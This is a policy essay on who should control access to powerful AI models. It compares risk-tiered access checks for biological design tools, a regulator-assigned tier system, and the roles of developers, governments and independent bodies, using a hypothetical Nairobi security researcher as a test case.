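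| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
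| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Above level 1, using a tool through an API requires one step less evidence than downloading it, because the host keeps control of the tool.

Users must pass additional checks as the risk rises. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user passes an automated check of an email address or phone number and shows a link to a relevant institution or group. To establish a reason for access, the user might also show a passport or join a video call, and point to publications, conferences or an employer with a relevant mission. To verify a specific project, the reviewer also checks documents such as a grant, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from those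 used by companies that make DNA to order, which screen their customers and ask for more information when an order resembles part of a pathogen.

Developers can work out a tool's level by considering how someone might misuse it. They should consider a higher level if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. Each developer therefore decides the level of its own tool, and a lower level means less work and more users. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers lack the expertise for a full risk assessment, and that small teams with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even a simple registration system.

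They therefore favour shared platforms that would host tools and check users on behalf of many developers. Such a platform would give most AI developers the kind of intermediary that archives already have. A biologist whose model hasn't created competitors for her may not need an intermediary to keep access decisions fair, but it would save her from having to verify users' identities herself.

Carter and Butchello also warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An institutional email address proves little about someone's intentions, but reviewers are tempted to rely on it because it is easy to check. Some of their interviewees recommended flexible criteria and a human reviewer who can consider unusual cases.

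### A regulator that sorts models by purpose

Toh and Jain would take the decision away from developers. Their three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work, are named after what users want to do, but a user's purpose counts for less than the names suggest. A regulator would rate each AI system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

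tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, use and safety)

A small model that a company offers as a school tutor would normally belong in Tier 1. If it can also work unattended for long periods and act on outside systems, its autonomy would push it towards Tier 3, whatever the company calls it. The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it is deployed. Toh and Jain reason that a single mistake or misuse does more damage when nobody is there to stop it.

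A good safety record widens access to a model within its tier but does not move the model to a lower tier. If tests show that users can remove a model's safeguards, the regulator allows only the narrowest access in its tier or provisionally moves it up a tier. Auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) would have structured access in Tiers 2 and 3.

The rule is easy to apply but blunt. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model at the frontier, so both would probably fall in Tier 3, which is for vetted organisations and purposes. The public would then lose access to the best chatbots, even those with safeguards against hacking. That would be a severe restriction, given that Anthropic tried to solve the same problem by offering the model in two versions. Because Tier 3 means "at or near the frontier", the regulator would also have to reassign models every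 few months as better ones appeared.

### The case for each decision-maker

Developers know their models best and can act fastest. They see how customers use a model, and they can close an account within minutes of noticing an attack. Anthropic started Glasswing without waiting for a law and enlarged the group with access within weeks. Developers also risk their reputations if a user they approved causes a disaster.

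The main objection to letting developers decide is their conflict of interest. A developer can refuse a rival and call it a security decision, or approve a large customer whose security is poor. An internal committee, such as the ethics committee that approves DeepSeek's riskier releases, does not remove the problem, because its members work for the same company. I am not aware of evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI refused anyone for commercial reasons, but without published criteria or reasons, an unsuccessful applicant cannot tell whether this happened to them.

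Governments can see threats that a single company cannot, because they have intelligence about hostile states and can compare models from every developer. They also answer to voters, at least in principle, and can compel unwilling companies to take part. Amodei's call for mandatory tests shows that some developers want governments to use this power. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner's hostile account for the Center for American Progress, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

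Conner objects that officials could abuse such a power in secret. He imagines an administration that makes one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. He has no evidence that this has happened, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models, and outsiders cannot check whether the fight affected the decision. He wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

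The law offers less protection than it might seem to. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that had no statute behind it, and Trump's order cites none. But the Commerce Department used export controls, which a statute already authorizes, and that statute exempts most such decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. Federal systems full of sensitive details about models could also attract attackers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

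An independent body would have no commercial or electoral stake in its decisions. It could publish its criteria, hear appeals and treat applicants the same way whichever developer they apply to. Toh and Jain recommend national AI safety institutes for this work, plus an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that computers use to communicate.

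It is hard to give such a body both independence and power. The British and American institutes are parts of their governments, so Conner's objection would still apply to them. The IETF has no power to punish anyone, and its standards succeed largely because a computer that doesn't follow them cannot exchange data with the others. A developer that ignored an access standard would lose nothing comparable, and might gain customers. An independent body would therefore need either legal authority or developers who had agreed in advance to accept its rulings. It would also need funding that neither a developer nor a minister could withdraw after an unwelcome decision.

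Developers could handle applications and watch for misuse, governments could set public thresholds and name people or organisations to exclude, and an independent panel could hear appeals. The panel would need far fewer staff than a body that reviewed every application, and it could decide most cases without access to the weights.

### A security researcher in Nairobi

Suppose a Kenyan researcher works alone in Nairobi. She has reported 15 flaws in free software that banks use, and the people who maintain it have thanked her publicly. She wants a model without the usual cybersecurity safeguards so that she can look for more flaws.

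The UK Data Service normally opens its controlled data only to researchers who are in the UK and have an organisation behind them, so it would be no help as a precedent for a researcher who is abroad or unaffiliated. The AI arrangements differ in how they treat such a researcher.

| Who decides, and how | What counts against her | What might help her | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's trusted-access programme | No employer | Her record of reported flaws | Uncertain |
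| The US restrictions of June 2026 | Her nationality | Nothing | Refusal |
| NTI's checks, adapted to cybersecurity | No grant or institution | A passport, a video call and the maintainers' thanks | Hosted access, but probably no download |
| Toh and Jain's Tier 3 | She is not an organisation | Access for auditors and red-teamers | Probably refusal |

Glasswing's expansion suggests that a developer would not reject her for living abroad, but Glasswing's members are organisations, not individuals. The exception in Toh and Jain's scheme fits her badly because it is for red-teamers, who test the model itself, and she wants to use the model to test banking software. NTI's checks suit her best because they allow a reasonable explanation where the usual evidence is missing, provided that a person reads it.

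There are reasons to be careful with her. An American developer would find it hard to sue her in Kenya, and she has no employer to discipline her. A criminal could also build a record of honest reports to get access. But her nationality is poor evidence on any of this, and a ban on foreigners would treat her the same as a stranger with no record.

Refusing her also protects less than it appears to, because anyone, including criminals, can download an open-weight model that is only some months behind. A refusal would keep her from using the better model during the months when the banks would benefit most from her work.

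Under the Five Safes, the developer could approve her in a stricter setting to offset the weaker evidence about her. It could give her hosted access only, limit that access to programs whose maintainers have agreed to the tests, and log her requests. The maintainers could vouch for her in place of an employer. If the developer still refused, it should tell her what evidence was missing and let her appeal to someone who doesn't work there.
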